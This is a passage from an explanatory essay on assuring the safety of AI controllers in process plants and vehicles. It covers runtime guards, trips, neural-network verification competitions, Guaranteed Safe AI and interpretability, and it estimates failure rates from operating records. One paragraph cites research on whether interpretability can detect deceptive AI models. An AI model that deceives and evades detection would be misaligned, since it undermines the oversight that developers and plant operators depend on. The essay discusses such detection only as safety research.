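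The multiplication is valid when demands are rare and the trip's failures are independent of the AI's. It can be wrong when demands are frequent, because many trip failures are hidden faults, such as a seized valve. Suppose a trip breaks once in 500 years on average and engineers test and repair it every year. Each fault lasts about half a year before a test reveals it, so the trip is broken about one-thousandth of the time. At ten demands a year, the multiplication gives one accident in 100 years. But the trip breaks only once in 500 years, so if the first accident reveals the fault and leads to a repair, accidents cannot happen more often than that. The multiplication is then too pessimistic, and the engineer should use the trip's failure rate over time instead. It can also be too optimistic, for example if frequent use wears out the valve.

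A fault that affects both the AI and the trip is more dangerous. Suppose the AI causes one demand a year, and one in 100 of these demands comes from a faulty sensor that the trip also uses, so the trip fails too. That alone adds one accident every 100 years. With the trip's ordinary failures included, there is about one accident every 91 years instead of one every 1,000. A better valve would hardly help, because most of the risk comes from the sensor.

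Bloomfield and Rushby are wary of multiplying the failure probabilities of two systems. If each system fails once in 10,000 demands, multiplying suggests that both will fail together only once in 100 million. They call this argument "simplistic" because some situations are hard for any system to interpret, so two different systems may fail in the same ones. They see no feasible way to prove that failures are independent, though engineers can gain modest confidence in independence and look for signs that it is absent. Independence is easier to argue for a pressure trip with its own sensor and valve than for two neural networks that interpret similar images.

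Engineers can also estimate the demand rate from the operating record. A few years of counting trips would show whether the AI causes about one demand a year or about ten, whereas nobody can watch a plant for 1,000 years to count its accidents. The engineers can then combine the demand rate with separate evidence about how reliable the trip is, so the record only has to support a modest claim about the AI.

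### The Fadhili gas plant

Aramco's Fadhili gas plant, where several AI agents run the acid gas unit, has used this arrangement on a larger scale than the Yokkaichi column. Such units remove poisonous hydrogen sulphide, among other gases, so a controller that mishandled it could do more harm than one that let a product go out of specification.

Yokogawa (2025) introduced the agents in three phases, starting with parts of the unit and ending with its core process. The company first built a simulator of the plant, trained the agents on it and evaluated their reliability. It then connected them to its CENTUM VP control system "to leverage the safety functions of the existing plant". Engineer Live's *AI agency* reports that the plant's safety and interlock functions "remained fully intact".

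Fadhili therefore looks like Winther and Fredriksen's case with an independent safety function. Neither account describes a separate guard between the AI and the interlocks, although the plant may have one. If it does not, the interlocks have to respond to every serious error by the agents that an operator misses.

Yokogawa defines autonomous control AI as AI robust enough to handle, "to a certain extent", situations it has not encountered before. The existing interlocks cover situations beyond that extent. The company also reports better process stability and a significant decrease in manual intervention, which may mean fewer demands on the interlocks. As at Yokkaichi, though, it does not report how often the interlocks acted before and after the change.

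### What a guard can check

How well a guard works depends on the rules it applies. In *Taming Silent Failures*, Yang and Wang (2025) propose FAME, a method that automatically turns written safety rules into guards. An engineer writes each rule in a mathematical notation for how signals may change over time. A rule might say, for example, that a brake must engage within 100 milliseconds of a hazard being detected. Software converts the rule into a small program that runs beside the AI and checks its inputs and outputs. If the AI breaks the rule, the program can trigger a stop, a switch to a simpler backup, or a more cautious mode such as driving slowly.

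Yang and Wang tried the method on a neural network that recognises pedestrians in a driving simulator. Their rule required the network to detect any pedestrian within 30 metres with a confidence above 0.8 in at least 90% of video frames. They ran 100 ordinary scenarios and 100 difficult ones with rain, fog, glare and partly hidden pedestrians. The network broke the rule in 31 of the difficult runs without an error message. The guard detected 29 of these failures and raised no false alarms in the ordinary runs.

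If a guard like this worked as well in service, and the response always came in time, it would reduce the demands on a trip behind it by a factor of about 15. That would make it a useful middle layer, but too weak to be the only protection against a fatal accident. The result probably overstates how well the guard works, because Yang and Wang counted a run as a failure when the network broke the same rule they had built the guard to check.

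In the two failures that the guard missed, the network confidently classified the pedestrian as something else, such as a statue. Yang and Wang call this a gap in the rules rather than a failure of the guard, and they suggest adding a rule that the network must never classify a real pedestrian as a statue. But applying that rule requires already knowing that the object is a pedestrian, which is what the network was supposed to determine.

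The guard on a pressure vessel avoids this difficulty because it can use a pressure sensor instead of the AI's interpretation. Bloomfield and Rushby call a system "assuredly guarded" if its guards use no AI to perceive or to act, and engineers can assure them by conventional means. One of their examples is an AI-controlled drone that must stay within a fixed block of airspace. The guard can use a conventional navigation system to locate the drone and a conventional guidance system to turn it back.

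### Objections to relying on guards

The main weakness of this approach for vehicles, including driverless mine trucks, is that guards may need AI to perceive their surroundings. Bloomfield and Rushby describe how an Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian who was pushing a bicycle in Arizona in 2018. The car detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, but its software kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or something else, and never worked out her path. A guard that used the same picture of the road would have made the same error.

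Bloomfield and Rushby suggest changing the task so that a simple guard is enough. A driverless shuttle bus with its own track, for example, does not need to recognise pedestrians in traffic. A mine could similarly keep people out of the area where its driverless trucks run. If the task cannot be changed this way, they would use different guards for different conditions or put a second AI between the main one and a conventional emergency brake. But they do not claim that a guard gives strong assurance if it relies on AI for perception, and they accept that such systems also need work on the trustworthiness of the AI itself.

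Winther and Fredriksen also warn that a guard that rejects unfamiliar commands may cancel the benefit of using AI. An emergency guard can also be crude. Bloomfield and Rushby imagine a car whose AI recognises an object ahead as a cardboard box and plans to drive over it. The guard detects only an unknown obstruction and brakes hard. The main AI may then have to choose worse manoeuvres to avoid setting off the guard. Bloomfield and Rushby propose a middle layer that changes lanes early, so that the guard rarely has to act.

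In process plants, this drawback may be acceptable. By the companies' own figures, the Yokkaichi controller saved steam even within its rule-based limits. A plant owner can also choose a guard that checks the state of the plant and acts late, but this gives the backup less time to recover.

A guard also adds faults of its own. It may miss a danger or react when nothing is wrong. An unnecessary shutdown costs money, and sudden braking on a clear road can cause the accident the guard was meant to prevent. Bloomfield and Rushby make the same point about ordinary safety equipment, noting that engineers who add a fire suppression system must also consider what happens when it fails.

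Proponents of this view would include the guard and the fallback in the assurance case, with separate evidence for each and an argument connecting them to the rest of the system. This is extra work, and someone has to check the connections for every plant. But when the guard is conventional, its rules were written by a person, and another person can read them and look for mistakes.

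## The view that the AI itself must be understood or proved safe

Guards and trips don't remove the need for evidence about the AI. Some tasks have no fallback that works without AI, and even a good trip protects a plant less well if the AI keeps setting it off. Some researchers therefore want to be able to predict what an AI will do.

Their best argument concerns rare conditions. Suppose a distillation column loses its cooling water while its level sensor is stuck, and that this happens about once in 30 years. A year of perfect telemetry will probably contain no example, so engineers cannot learn from it what the AI would do. An engineer can work out a conventional controller's response to every combination of readings. If she could do the same for a learned controller, it would not matter that this combination had never occurred.

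Another reason to seek a proof is that, after retraining, a computer may be able to repeat it on the new weights the same day, whereas a year of monitoring data would take another year to collect.

Developers can get evidence about the AI itself by choosing a model simple enough to read, by documenting and checking each stage of its development, by proving properties of the finished network, or by trying to decode what its internal signals represent.

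### Models simple enough to read

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin made the best-known case for readable models in *Stop explaining black box machine learning models for high stakes decisions and use interpretable models instead* (2019). She objects to explaining an opaque model with a simpler program. Nobody would need the opaque model if the simpler program always gave the same answers. If their answers sometimes differ, the program's explanations are sometimes wrong, and the user cannot tell when.

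Durán and Jongsma have a similar worry about explanation programs, but they conclude that people should rely on evidence of reliability, while Rudin concludes that people should use a model that needs no second program to explain it. One of her example models uses three short rules about age, sex and earlier offences to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. It is about as accurate as COMPAS, a proprietary system that American courts have used. She denies that accuracy and readability generally conflict when the inputs are meaningful quantities, such as ages and counts, rather than pixels. Temperatures and flows in a plant are also meaningful quantities.

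A readable valve controller might be a decision tree with a dozen branches. One branch could close the valve by 2% if the level is above 60% and the feed is falling. An engineer can check every branch, including those the plant has never used.

However, reading a rule shows what the controller will command but not how the column will respond, especially if ten other loops are reacting at the same time. A decision tree with thousands of branches is also no easier to check than a neural network, and Rudin's examples mostly involve prediction rather than control. The two conventional methods that failed at Yokkaichi were both fairly readable, which suggests that some processes do require a choice between performance and simplicity. That evidence is inconclusive, because a small learned tree might have worked.

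### Evidence from each stage of development

If the finished model is too complex to read, developers can still document and check how they made it. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues at the University of York set out a method for this, known as AMLAS, in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems* (2021). It has six stages: defining the component's role in the safety of the whole system, writing its safety requirements, collecting data, training the model, verifying it, and deploying it. Each stage produces evidence and a written argument, and together these form the part of the assurance case that covers the AI.

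For the pressure vessel, the engineers might start from the danger of rupture and require that the AI never open the feed valve beyond 40%. They would then have to show that the training data include start-ups, cold weather and faulty sensors, or explain why some of these do not matter. Later they would test the model on data its developers had not used. A reviewer could find that the data include no winter operation, a gap that good telemetry from a summer would not reveal.

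The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) introduces a similar idea, "learning assurance", in its guidance on AI that learns from data. It means planned checks on the data, the training and the finished model. These checks are meant to show that developers have found and corrected errors and that the model works on inputs it has not seen.

Much of this was still in preparation in 2025 and 2026. EASA has proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation. According to the trade news site Unmanned Airspace, the specifications prepare the industry for AI that assists people or works with them as a team, and EASA planned a second proposal in 2026 to apply the framework to particular areas of aviation. A joint committee of two standards bodies, SAE International and EUROCAE (2025), was writing guidelines for developing aircraft systems that use machine learning. The committee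 hoped to publish them in June 2026, but a EUROCAE listing gives the end of 2026 as the target.

This kind of evidence can expose a wrong requirement before anyone gets hurt, which is valuable if most control-system failures originate before the system enters service, as they did in HSE's sample. But the evidence is hard to turn into a failure rate. A team can follow all six stages carefully and still produce a network that responds dangerously to an unusual set of readings.

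In *Assuring Safety-Critical Machine Learning Enabled Systems*, NASA's Goodloe explains why testing does not close this gap. He compares learned systems with conventional aircraft software. For the most critical software, testers must show that their tests made every decision in the code come out each possible way. The usual equivalent for a neural network is to make every neuron activate at least once, which Goodloe considers easy to achieve and not very meaningful. Testing on examples held back from training supports a statistical argument at best.

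Goodloe traces the difficulty to the lack of what he calls an actionable specification, a statement of the required behaviour precise enough to check. Nobody can write one for recognising a hummingbird, and a large collection of bird photographs is not a substitute. But a limit on a valve is easy to write down, so an engineer can try to prove that a network obeys it.

### What a proof about a network covers

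A very small controller shows how such a proof works. Suppose it opens the feed valve when the pressure in the vessel falls below its setpoint of 2.0 bar. Its only input, x, is the shortfall in tenths of a bar. It has two artificial neurons, a and b, each of which outputs zero unless its input is positive:

a = max(0, x)

b = max(0, x − 1)

valve opening in percent = 20 + 10a − 10b

The engineer wants to prove that the valve never opens beyond 40% at pressures from 1.6 to 2.0 bar, which means x from 0 to 4. She could test x at 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 and get openings of 20, 30, 30, 30 and 30%, but infinitely many readings between those points would remain untested.

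A verification tool works with the whole range instead. Over this range, a lies between 0 and 4 and b between 0 and 3. Combining the largest a with the smallest b gives 20 + 40 − 0 = 60%, which is over the limit. This bound is too pessimistic, because a is 4 only when x is 4, and b is then 3. So the tool splits the problem according to whether b is active:

- **If x is at most 1**, b is zero and the opening is 20 + 10x, which is at most 30%.
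- **If x is at least 1**, the opening is 20 + 10x − 10(x − 1), which is always 30%.

The valve therefore stays below 40% for every reading in the range, including readings the plant has never produced. If the property had been false, the tool could have returned a value of x that breaks it, and the engineers could have replayed that case.

With several inputs, the range becomes a box, for example every pressure from 1.6 to 2.0 bar combined with every temperature from 20 to 80°C. The method is the same, but each neuron that may be active or inactive within the box can double the number of cases, so 300 such neurons could give 2³⁰⁰ cases, or about 2 followed by 90 zeros. Verification tools can often avoid checking every case separately because many neurons never switch within the box, and a good bound can settle a huge number of cases at once.

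### The 2026 verification competition

Researchers compare these tools in a yearly competition. The organisers' 2026 report, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026), covers 13 tools and 24 sets of problems in its main track. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) lists 8 teams and 16 sets.

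Each problem consists of a network, a property and a time limit. A tool scores by proving the property or by finding an input that breaks it. The 2026 winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, or about 94%. It proved the property in 1,982 and found a counterexample in 1,182.

The table gives its results on some of the sets. The parameters are mainly the network's weights.

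| Network's task | Parameters | Inputs | Proved | Counterexample | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping a simulated drone stable | 275 | 6 | 68 | 12 | 0 |
| Advising aircraft how to avoid collisions (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 5 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Predicting the remaining life of aircraft parts | 60,000 to 262,000 | 400 to 800 | 45 | 17 | 0 |
| Predicting settings for an electricity grid | 4,000 to 680,000 | 22 to 402 | 62 | 6 | 1 |
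| Classifying small images with a transformer | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Classifying small images into 100 classes | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Classifying large images (VGGNet-16) | 138 million | about 150,000 | 18 | 0 | 0 |

Size is clearly not the only thing that makes a network hard to verify. The tool decided every problem for a network with 138 million parameters, but left more than a third undecided for transformers with fewer than 80,000, which have a more intricate design. The difficulty also depends on what the property covers. Image problems are usually about whether the answer stays the same when some pixels of one picture change slightly, so a proof for one picture does not cover the next. A controller needs a proof for its whole operating range, which is more practical with five inputs than with 150,000.

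The 94% is not the chance of verifying a typical industrial controller, because participants voted on which problem sets to include in the main track. Almost a third of the track's problems came from one set, in which very small networks classify sentences, and without it the winner's figure falls to about 91%. However, the time limits were short, about two minutes for each collision-avoidance problem, and a plant owner could let a tool run for a week.

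The tools can also be wrong. The organisers penalised NeuralSAT for 94 incorrect results or missing counterexamples, and the winner for one. On the transformer problems, ACT reported that all 200 properties held, compared with 123 for the winner. Nobody showed that any of ACT's answers was false, but the problems' designers had already removed most cases with known counterexamples, so a mistaken proof could easily have gone unnoticed. The overall runner-up, Vibecheck, incurred no penalties, although its developers had an AI coding assistant write it in two months. In the long term, the organisers want each tool to output a proof that a separate program can check, so that users need not trust the tool.

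Rounding can also affect the results. On 50 problems about adaptive cruise control, the winner proved 34 properties while two other tools reported counterexamples for 17. That makes 51, so the tools must have disagreed about at least one problem. The rules allowed for this by giving credit to a counterexample that missed by no more than 0.0001. An engineer who must keep a valve below 40% can avoid the difficulty by proving a limit of 39%.

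### From the valve to the vessel

A proof that the feed valve stays below 40% does not show that the vessel is safe. For that, the engineer has to prove something about the pressure. The pressure depends on how the vessel responds to the valve, so she needs a mathematical model of the vessel as well as the network.

Suppose that, according to the model, each control cycle halves the distance between the pressure and its setpoint. A deviation of 0.2 bar becomes 0.1 bar, then 0.05 bar. Engineers call a quantity that shrinks like this a Lyapunov function. If they can show that it shrinks like this from every state in a region, and that the system cannot leave the region, they have proved that the system settles at the setpoint.

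No model is exact, however. If the real pressure can differ from the model's prediction by up to d bar in each cycle, then:

next deviation ≤ half the current deviation + d

Once the deviation is no more than 2d, it stays within that bound. If d is 0.02 bar, the pressure stays within 0.04 bar of the setpoint. If deposits in a pipe raise d to 0.1 bar, the bound widens to 0.2 bar, and the original guarantee no longer holds even though the network and the mathematics have not changed.

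The competition's drone set represents the drone's motion with a small neural network trained to approximate the physics, because this makes the problem easier for the tools. The 68 proofs therefore apply only to this approximation, and someone would have to bound the difference between it and a real drone before relying on them for the real one.

In every cycle, a monitor can use telemetry to compare the measured pressure with the model's prediction. If they differ by more than 0.02 bar, the operators know that the proof no longer applies. This is easier than showing that an opaque controller is safe, because the monitor only has to check a stated assumption, but it requires an accurate sensor.

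### Guaranteed Safe AI and the British programme

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes extending this approach to much more capable AI. In its framework, a world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings, a safety specification states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a checkable proof that the AI meets the specification according to the world model. The guarantee can be probabilistic, such as an upper bound on the chance of a harmful release.

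The world model is the hardest part to supply. It may be a few equations with a known error for one vessel, but for a hospital ward or a mine with people walking about, it would have to predict human behaviour. A proof based on a poor prediction could be worse than no proof if people trusted it. Bloomfield and Rushby mention proposals for Guaranteed Safe AI only briefly and "consider them speculative".

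Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has funded work on the idea since mid-2024, through a programme with £59 million in backing, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page. The programme originally aimed to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees, and to build agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind a verified "gatekeeper".

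The programme has since changed direction. Dalrymple, who then led it, stopped an £18 million competition to develop specialised machine-learning systems. He explained in an interview, ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), that general AI models had improved faster than he expected, and he thought they would soon have many of the necessary abilities anyway. ARIA decided to put more effort into the mathematical tools these models would use.

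Ammann, his successor as director, confirms in *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised plan of May 2026, that the £18 million went to tools. She also says that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The first applications are in cybersecurity, where teams use AI to write software with machine-checked proofs of its security. She lists industrial process control, water systems and medical-device controllers as possible later applications. The programme is due to end in late 2027, which leaves limited time to reach them.

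Ammann accepts that it may not be feasible to prove directly that a neural network keeps a power grid stable. She favours neural certificates, in which a second network learns something like a Lyapunov function and a small, trusted program checks it. Finding the certificate may take a lot of computing, but checking it takes much less, and a badly trained certificate fails the check. The competition included a set of problems of this kind, with networks of 1,000 to 4,000 parameters and properties that had to hold over the whole range of states. Three tools decided all 12 problems, proving six and refuting six.

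Ammann's example of an automated system for a physical process has a main controller, a runtime monitor and a backup controller, with a certificate covering their combined behaviour. This is close to the Simplex architecture. People who favour proofs and those who favour runtime safeguards could therefore build much the same plant, though they might disagree about how much to prove about the main controller.

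### Reading a network's internal representations

Interpretability researchers try to find out what the signals inside a trained network represent and how the network uses them. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, argued for this work in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025). He thinks opacity keeps AI out of some safety-critical uses because developers cannot set limits on its behaviour. He hopes for something like a medical scan that would reveal a model's faults, and he set his company the goal of using interpretability to reliably detect most problems in its models by 2027.

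Neural networks are hard to understand partly because a single artificial neuron often responds to several unrelated things. Researchers may therefore train a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to express the first network's signals as combinations of "features", only a few of which are active at a time. Many features correspond to something a person can recognise, such as a place.

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, used related methods to trace how one of Anthropic's models names the capital of the state that contains Dallas. They found an intermediate step that represented Texas. When they replaced it with the features for California, the model answered Sacramento instead of Austin. This is better evidence than the model's own explanation would be, because the researchers changed the supposed cause and saw the answer change.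 But their method gave satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, doubts that such methods will become reliable enough to support a safety argument on their own. In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025), he points out that they leave part of a network's activity unexplained, and that failing to find a dangerous mechanism does not show that none exists. He still thinks the work is worth doing as one layer of protection among several. Earlier that year, his team had reported that sparse autoencoders did worse than a much simpler technique, the linear probe, at detecting harmful intent in users' requests. A linear probe is a weighted sum of the network's internal signals, trained to detect one chosen thing.

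Nanda's doubts are especially serious for industrial plants, where a safety claim needs a numerical probability of failure. Even a scan that found most of a controller's faults could not show which safety integrity level (SIL) the controller meets. Goodloe has a similar reservation about explanations in general. A recording of why a system acted helps investigators after an accident, and seeing its internal signals helps developers find bugs, but he does not see how either improves assurance before the system enters service.

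Most of this research concerns language models, and its findings may differ for controllers. A network that runs one column has far fewer things to represent, and engineers can measure many of them independently. They could test whether the network relies on the level sensor alone or also uses the flows to detect a false reading. The result would help predict how the network would respond to a stuck sensor, which a record of normal operation might never show.

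### Large networks and small controllers

The main objection to this view is that it works only for systems too simple to need AI. Goodloe finds that formal methods do very well on small examples but are hard to scale up. The competition's results support this finding for large networks. Although they include 18 proofs for VGGNet-16, those proofs cover only limited changes to chosen pictures. No one has a formula for "every pedestrian" that a tool could check against a car's camera images.

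But controllers in plants can be small. The collision-avoidance networks have 300 neurons each, and the tools can now complete in about two minutes checks that originally took anywhere from seconds to days, and some that the original researchers never finished. A network that sets one valve from five or six readings could be a similar size, and engineers already write down the physical limits it must respect for the alarms and trips. The objection about scale is weak for a controller like this, and an owner who relies only on the operating record gives up evidence that may be fairly easy to get.

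The reply covers fewer controllers than it first appears to. A controller that reads 30 sensors and stores the last ten values of each has 300 inputs. The tools handled 400 to 800 inputs in the set about aircraft parts, but many of those properties started from one recorded case, and the robustness properties varied only 2 to 16 of the inputs. Proving a property across the full range of all 300 inputs would be much harder. The proof also applies to one fixed set of weights, so a controller that keeps learning while it runs would need a new proof after every change. These methods are far from able to verify a language model that plans a plant's production.

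A proof may be unnecessary for the simplest limits. A mechanical stop can keep a valve from opening beyond 40% whatever the network commands. Goodloe notes that runtime checks need the same precise specifications as proofs do. An engineer who can write a rule for a verification tool can usually enforce it with a runtime check too. Proofs are most useful where overriding the AI is dangerous or where there is no good alternative command, as might happen on a ventilator.

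## How much a failure-free record proves

The AI at Yokkaichi ran its distillation column for 840 hours in early 2022 without a reported accident. If accidents occur at a constant rate and none went unreported, the 95% upper confidence limit on that rate is about one accident every 280 hours.

### The 3/n rule

Assume that a controller fails dangerously at a constant rate of λ failures per hour, and that what happens in one hour does not affect the next. The chance that it runs for n hours without a failure is then e^(−λn). The higher the rate, the less likely a long clean run becomes. To find the bound, the engineer looks for the rate at which a clean run of n hours would happen only 5% of the time:

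e^(−λn) = 0.05

λn = ln 20 ≈ 3

λ ≈ 3/n

If the true failure rate were above 3/n per hour, the chance of running n hours without a failure would be below 5%. Engineers therefore call 3/n the 95% upper bound on the failure rate. The 99% bound is 4.6/n. For a trip, n counts demands instead of hours, so 30 demands without a failure give a 95% upper bound of about 1 in 10 on the probability of failure on demand, and 3,000 give a bound of about 1 in 1,000. *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (Ladkin and Littlewood, 2015) gives the same multiples for the safety integrity levels.

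After 840 hours, the bound is one dangerous failure in 280 hours, or about one every 12 days. The column's true failure rate may be thousands of times lower, but a controller that failed every 12 days on average would have had a 5% chance of running for 840 hours without a failure. A year of failure-free operation, about 8,000 hours with time off for maintenance, would lower the bound to one failure in 2,700 hours, or about one every 16 weeks.

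SIL 1 allows at most one dangerous failure per 100,000 hours. Showing that a system meets this limit takes 300,000 hours of operation without one, or 34 years. Showing that it meets the SIL 3 limit takes about 3,400 years.

The calculation still works after a single failure, but the bound rises from 3/n to about 4.7/n, so supporting the SIL 1 claim takes 54 years instead of 34. This assumes that nobody changes the controller after the failure, but somebody almost certainly will if the failure was dangerous.

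Some useful claims take much less time to support. To show that an AI causes at most one demand a year on a trip, the owner needs about three years with no demands, or just under five years with one.

### Conditions behind the rule

Ladkin and Littlewood wrote their guidance because some developers want to "put in the numbers" from their logs and read off a SIL. In one of their scenarios, a client with about 100 million failure-free hours on an operating system wants to claim SIL 3. The rule requires only 30 million hours for that level, but Ladkin and Littlewood would still refuse the claim unless the client showed that several conditions hold.

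One condition is that future inputs occur with the same frequencies as past ones, which Ladkin and Littlewood take to mean identical, not just similar. Their example is software with a hidden maintenance mode, in which it routinely fails at its normal job. The developer's logs contain no operation in that mode. If a new plant occasionally sends the combination of inputs that switches the mode on, the software will fail there, even though all the plant's other inputs match the logs. No distillation column could meet this condition literally, because no two winters are the same. A plant owner can reasonably ask for a weaker requirement, that next year brings no dangerous conditions missing from the record, but the record cannot show that either.

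Someone must also have noticed and recorded every failure. Good safeguards make this harder, because an interlock or an operator may correct a dangerous command before it does harm. That still counts as a failure by the AI, even though the product stays within specification. Yokogawa said that "basically" no human intervention was required during the 840 hours. If operators stepped in once to correct a dangerous error, the bound rises from one failure in 280 hours to one in 177.

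The log may also record failures in too little detail. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) study a self-driving car's classifier, which can fail by missing a danger or by raising a false alarm. They find that when the log doesn't distinguish between these two types of failure, it can lead to dangerously optimistic claims, even if the assessor tries to use it cautiously. Sorting the failures afterwards is not easy, because if the car brakes and nothing happens, someone has to work out what would have happened without the braking.

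Independence between hours may be the hardest condition for a process plant to meet. A cold week is 168 consecutive hours of similar weather. If the danger comes from a hard freeze that happens once each winter, a year's 8,000 hours of operation include only one test of it. One winter without a failure shows, with 95% confidence, only that the chance of failing in a winter is below 95%.

Ladkin and Littlewood add that a careful assessor can miss hidden influences. A developer assured assessors that its software did not depend on satellite navigation signals. The assessors switched on a jammer, and the software soon stopped working as intended. Years of operation with a good signal would not have exposed the dependence.

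### The two papers of 1993

Butler and Finelli of NASA calculated how long it would take to observe a failure in an aircraft system in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). Their example is a system that may fail with a probability of one in a billion during a ten-hour flight, or about once in 10 billion hours. The expected wait for a single failure is over 1.1 million years with one copy on test, and 114 years with 10,000 copies.

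They also examined a popular shortcut, in which developers test a program, repair each fault they find, and extrapolate the improvement to estimate the repaired program's reliability. In one experiment, the probability of failure per input fell from 0.98 to below 0.001 as programmers removed six faults. Butler and Finelli extended that trend and found that the program would meet the aircraft requirement after 23 repairs, but finding the 23rd fault alone would take about 340,000 years. Testing takes this long because it finds the frequent faults early, and the rare ones that remain take longer and longer to appear.

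Butler and Finelli's word "infeasible" applies to rates below one failure in 10 million hours, which is where SIL 3 begins. Many plants don't need rates that low. Butler and Finelli also accept an exception for slow systems that engineers can test much faster than real time, and a distillation column may be one. A simulator that runs 1,000 times faster than the column could produce 30 million hours in about 12 days on 100 computers. Those hours are not an operating record, and they are only as reliable as the simulator. Looking back on two decades of faster computers, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) argue in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* that once tests are easy to run, the main doubt is whether the test equipment reproduces reality and judges the results correctly.

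Their original paper, *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (1993), turned the question round. Instead of bounding the failure rate, Littlewood and Strigini asked how long the clean run is likely to continue. They used Bayesian statistics, in which the assessor starts with beliefs about the failure rate and updates them with the evidence. An assessor who starts with no opinion, treating every rate as equally plausible, gets a simple result after n clean hours:

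chance of t more clean hours = n / (n + t)

When t = n, this is one half, so after a clean year the odds of another are about even. The chance of nine more clean years is one in ten. An owner can be 95% sure of avoiding a failure for only the next n/19 hours. That is less than two days based on the 840-hour test, and about two and a half weeks based on a clean year of 8,000 hours.

These figures agree with the 3/n rule, because the same starting beliefs leave a 5% chance that the rate is above 3/n. They are also rather pessimistic, because they assume that one failure a minute is as plausible beforehand as one a century, which hardly anyone who installs a controller believes. Littlewood and Strigini admit that this starting point is unrealistic, so they also considered an assessor with a definite prior opinion. In their example, she concludes after 1,000 failure-free hours that the system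 has a 50% chance of running for a million hours without failing. To reach that conclusion, she must have put the chance at 46% before the test, so the 1,000 hours raised her estimate by only four percentage points.

### Adding up the hours of many sites

An owner who cannot wait 34 years can look for 34 identical installations and observe them for one year. Their operating hours can be added together if they all have the same failure rate.

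| Claim, at 95% confidence | Clean hours needed | Years at one site | Identical sites needed to show it in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| At most one demand a year on a trip | 26,000 | 3 | 3 |
| Weakest SIL 1 rate | 300,000 | 34 | 34 |
| Weakest SIL 2 rate | 3 million | 340 | 340 |
| Weakest SIL 3 rate | 30 million | 3,400 | 3,400 |
| Weakest SIL 4 rate | 300 million | 34,000 | 34,000 |

This is an advantage for mass-produced equipment. A maker of insulin pumps might well have 3,400 in use with the same software, but the column at Yokkaichi may be the only one of its kind.

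Even identical controllers may fail at different rates. If 100 sites each run for 8,000 hours without a failure, the pooled bound is one failure in about 267,000 hours. But 99 of those sites could be perfectly safe while the last has an unusual feed that causes a failure every 20,000 hours on average. That site would still have a 67% chance of running for 8,000 hours without a failure, which would give the fleet a perfect record. The pooled bound would then be correct as an average over the fleet, but too optimistic by a factor of 13 for the people who work at the last site.

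In *CUBICS*, Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026) raise this objection to pooling for machine-learning components, whose performance depends strongly on circumstances. A vision system is more likely to fail in heavy rain than in clear weather, and a single failure rate hides the difference. They propose dividing operation into situations, such as rain at night, estimating a failure rate for each, and weighting the rates by how often the situations occur. When they tried this on an object detector for cars, they found weaknesses and gaps in the data that a single rate had masked.

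Dividing the record also shows how little evidence some parts of it contain. If a column spends 40 of its 8,000 hours starting up, the upper bound on its failure rate during start-up is one failure in 13 hours. Start-ups are among the more dangerous periods in many plants, so the yearly average may offer little reassurance.

Pooling also cannot replace long observation. Observing thousands of pumps for one year cannot reveal a fault that appears only in a pump's third year, for example because stored data slowly fills the memory. And if all the pumps ran through the same mild winter, their record doesn't show how they would perform in a harsh one.

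Pooling the records of different products from one supplier gives only limited assurance about its next product. Littlewood and Strigini consider an assessor who starts with no opinion of the supplier's methods. After n successes in n projects, the chance that the next one succeeds is (n + 1)/(n + 2). If all ten of a supplier's controllers were good enough, there is still a one in 12 chance that the eleventh is not. Littlewood and Strigini consider even this optimistic, because nobody has a convincing measure of how similar two software products are.

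### Starting with confidence in the design

Engineers do certify aircraft software despite this arithmetic, and its safety record is good. Bloomfield and Rushby explain this by noting that the even odds apply only "in the absence of other information". Examining how a system was designed and built provides such information.

Conservative Bayesian inference is the method for combining the two. The assessor states only the few beliefs about the failure rate that she can justify, and the calculation then uses whichever full set of beliefs fits them and gives the lowest confidence, as *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) explains.

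In a simple version, she is 95% sure that the controller contains no dangerous fault at all. Bloomfield and Rushby report that after n clean hours she can then expect about 10n more. To see why, let c be her confidence beforehand. If there is a fault after all, let λ be the failure rate that it causes. Then:

chance of t more clean hours = (c + (1 − c)e^(−λ(n + t))) / (c + (1 − c)e^(−λn))

She does not know λ, so she uses the value that makes the result as low as possible. The worst fault is rare enough to have stayed hidden for n hours but frequent enough to appear in the next 10n. A fault with a very high λ would probably have appeared already, and one with a very low λ does little harm. The table gives the result for different levels of initial confidence.

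| Confidence beforehand that there is no dangerous fault | Worst-case chance of 10n clean hours, before any record | The same chance after n clean hours |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 95% | 96% |
| 50% | 50% | 60% |
| 10% | 10% | 16% |

An assessor with no opinion would give the next 10n hours a 9% chance of passing without a failure. Nearly all of the improvement from 9% to 96% comes from the first column. The record itself reduces the chance of a failure in the next 10n hours only from 5% to about 4%. It has a larger effect over a shorter period, reducing the chance of a failure in the next n hours from 5% to about 1%.

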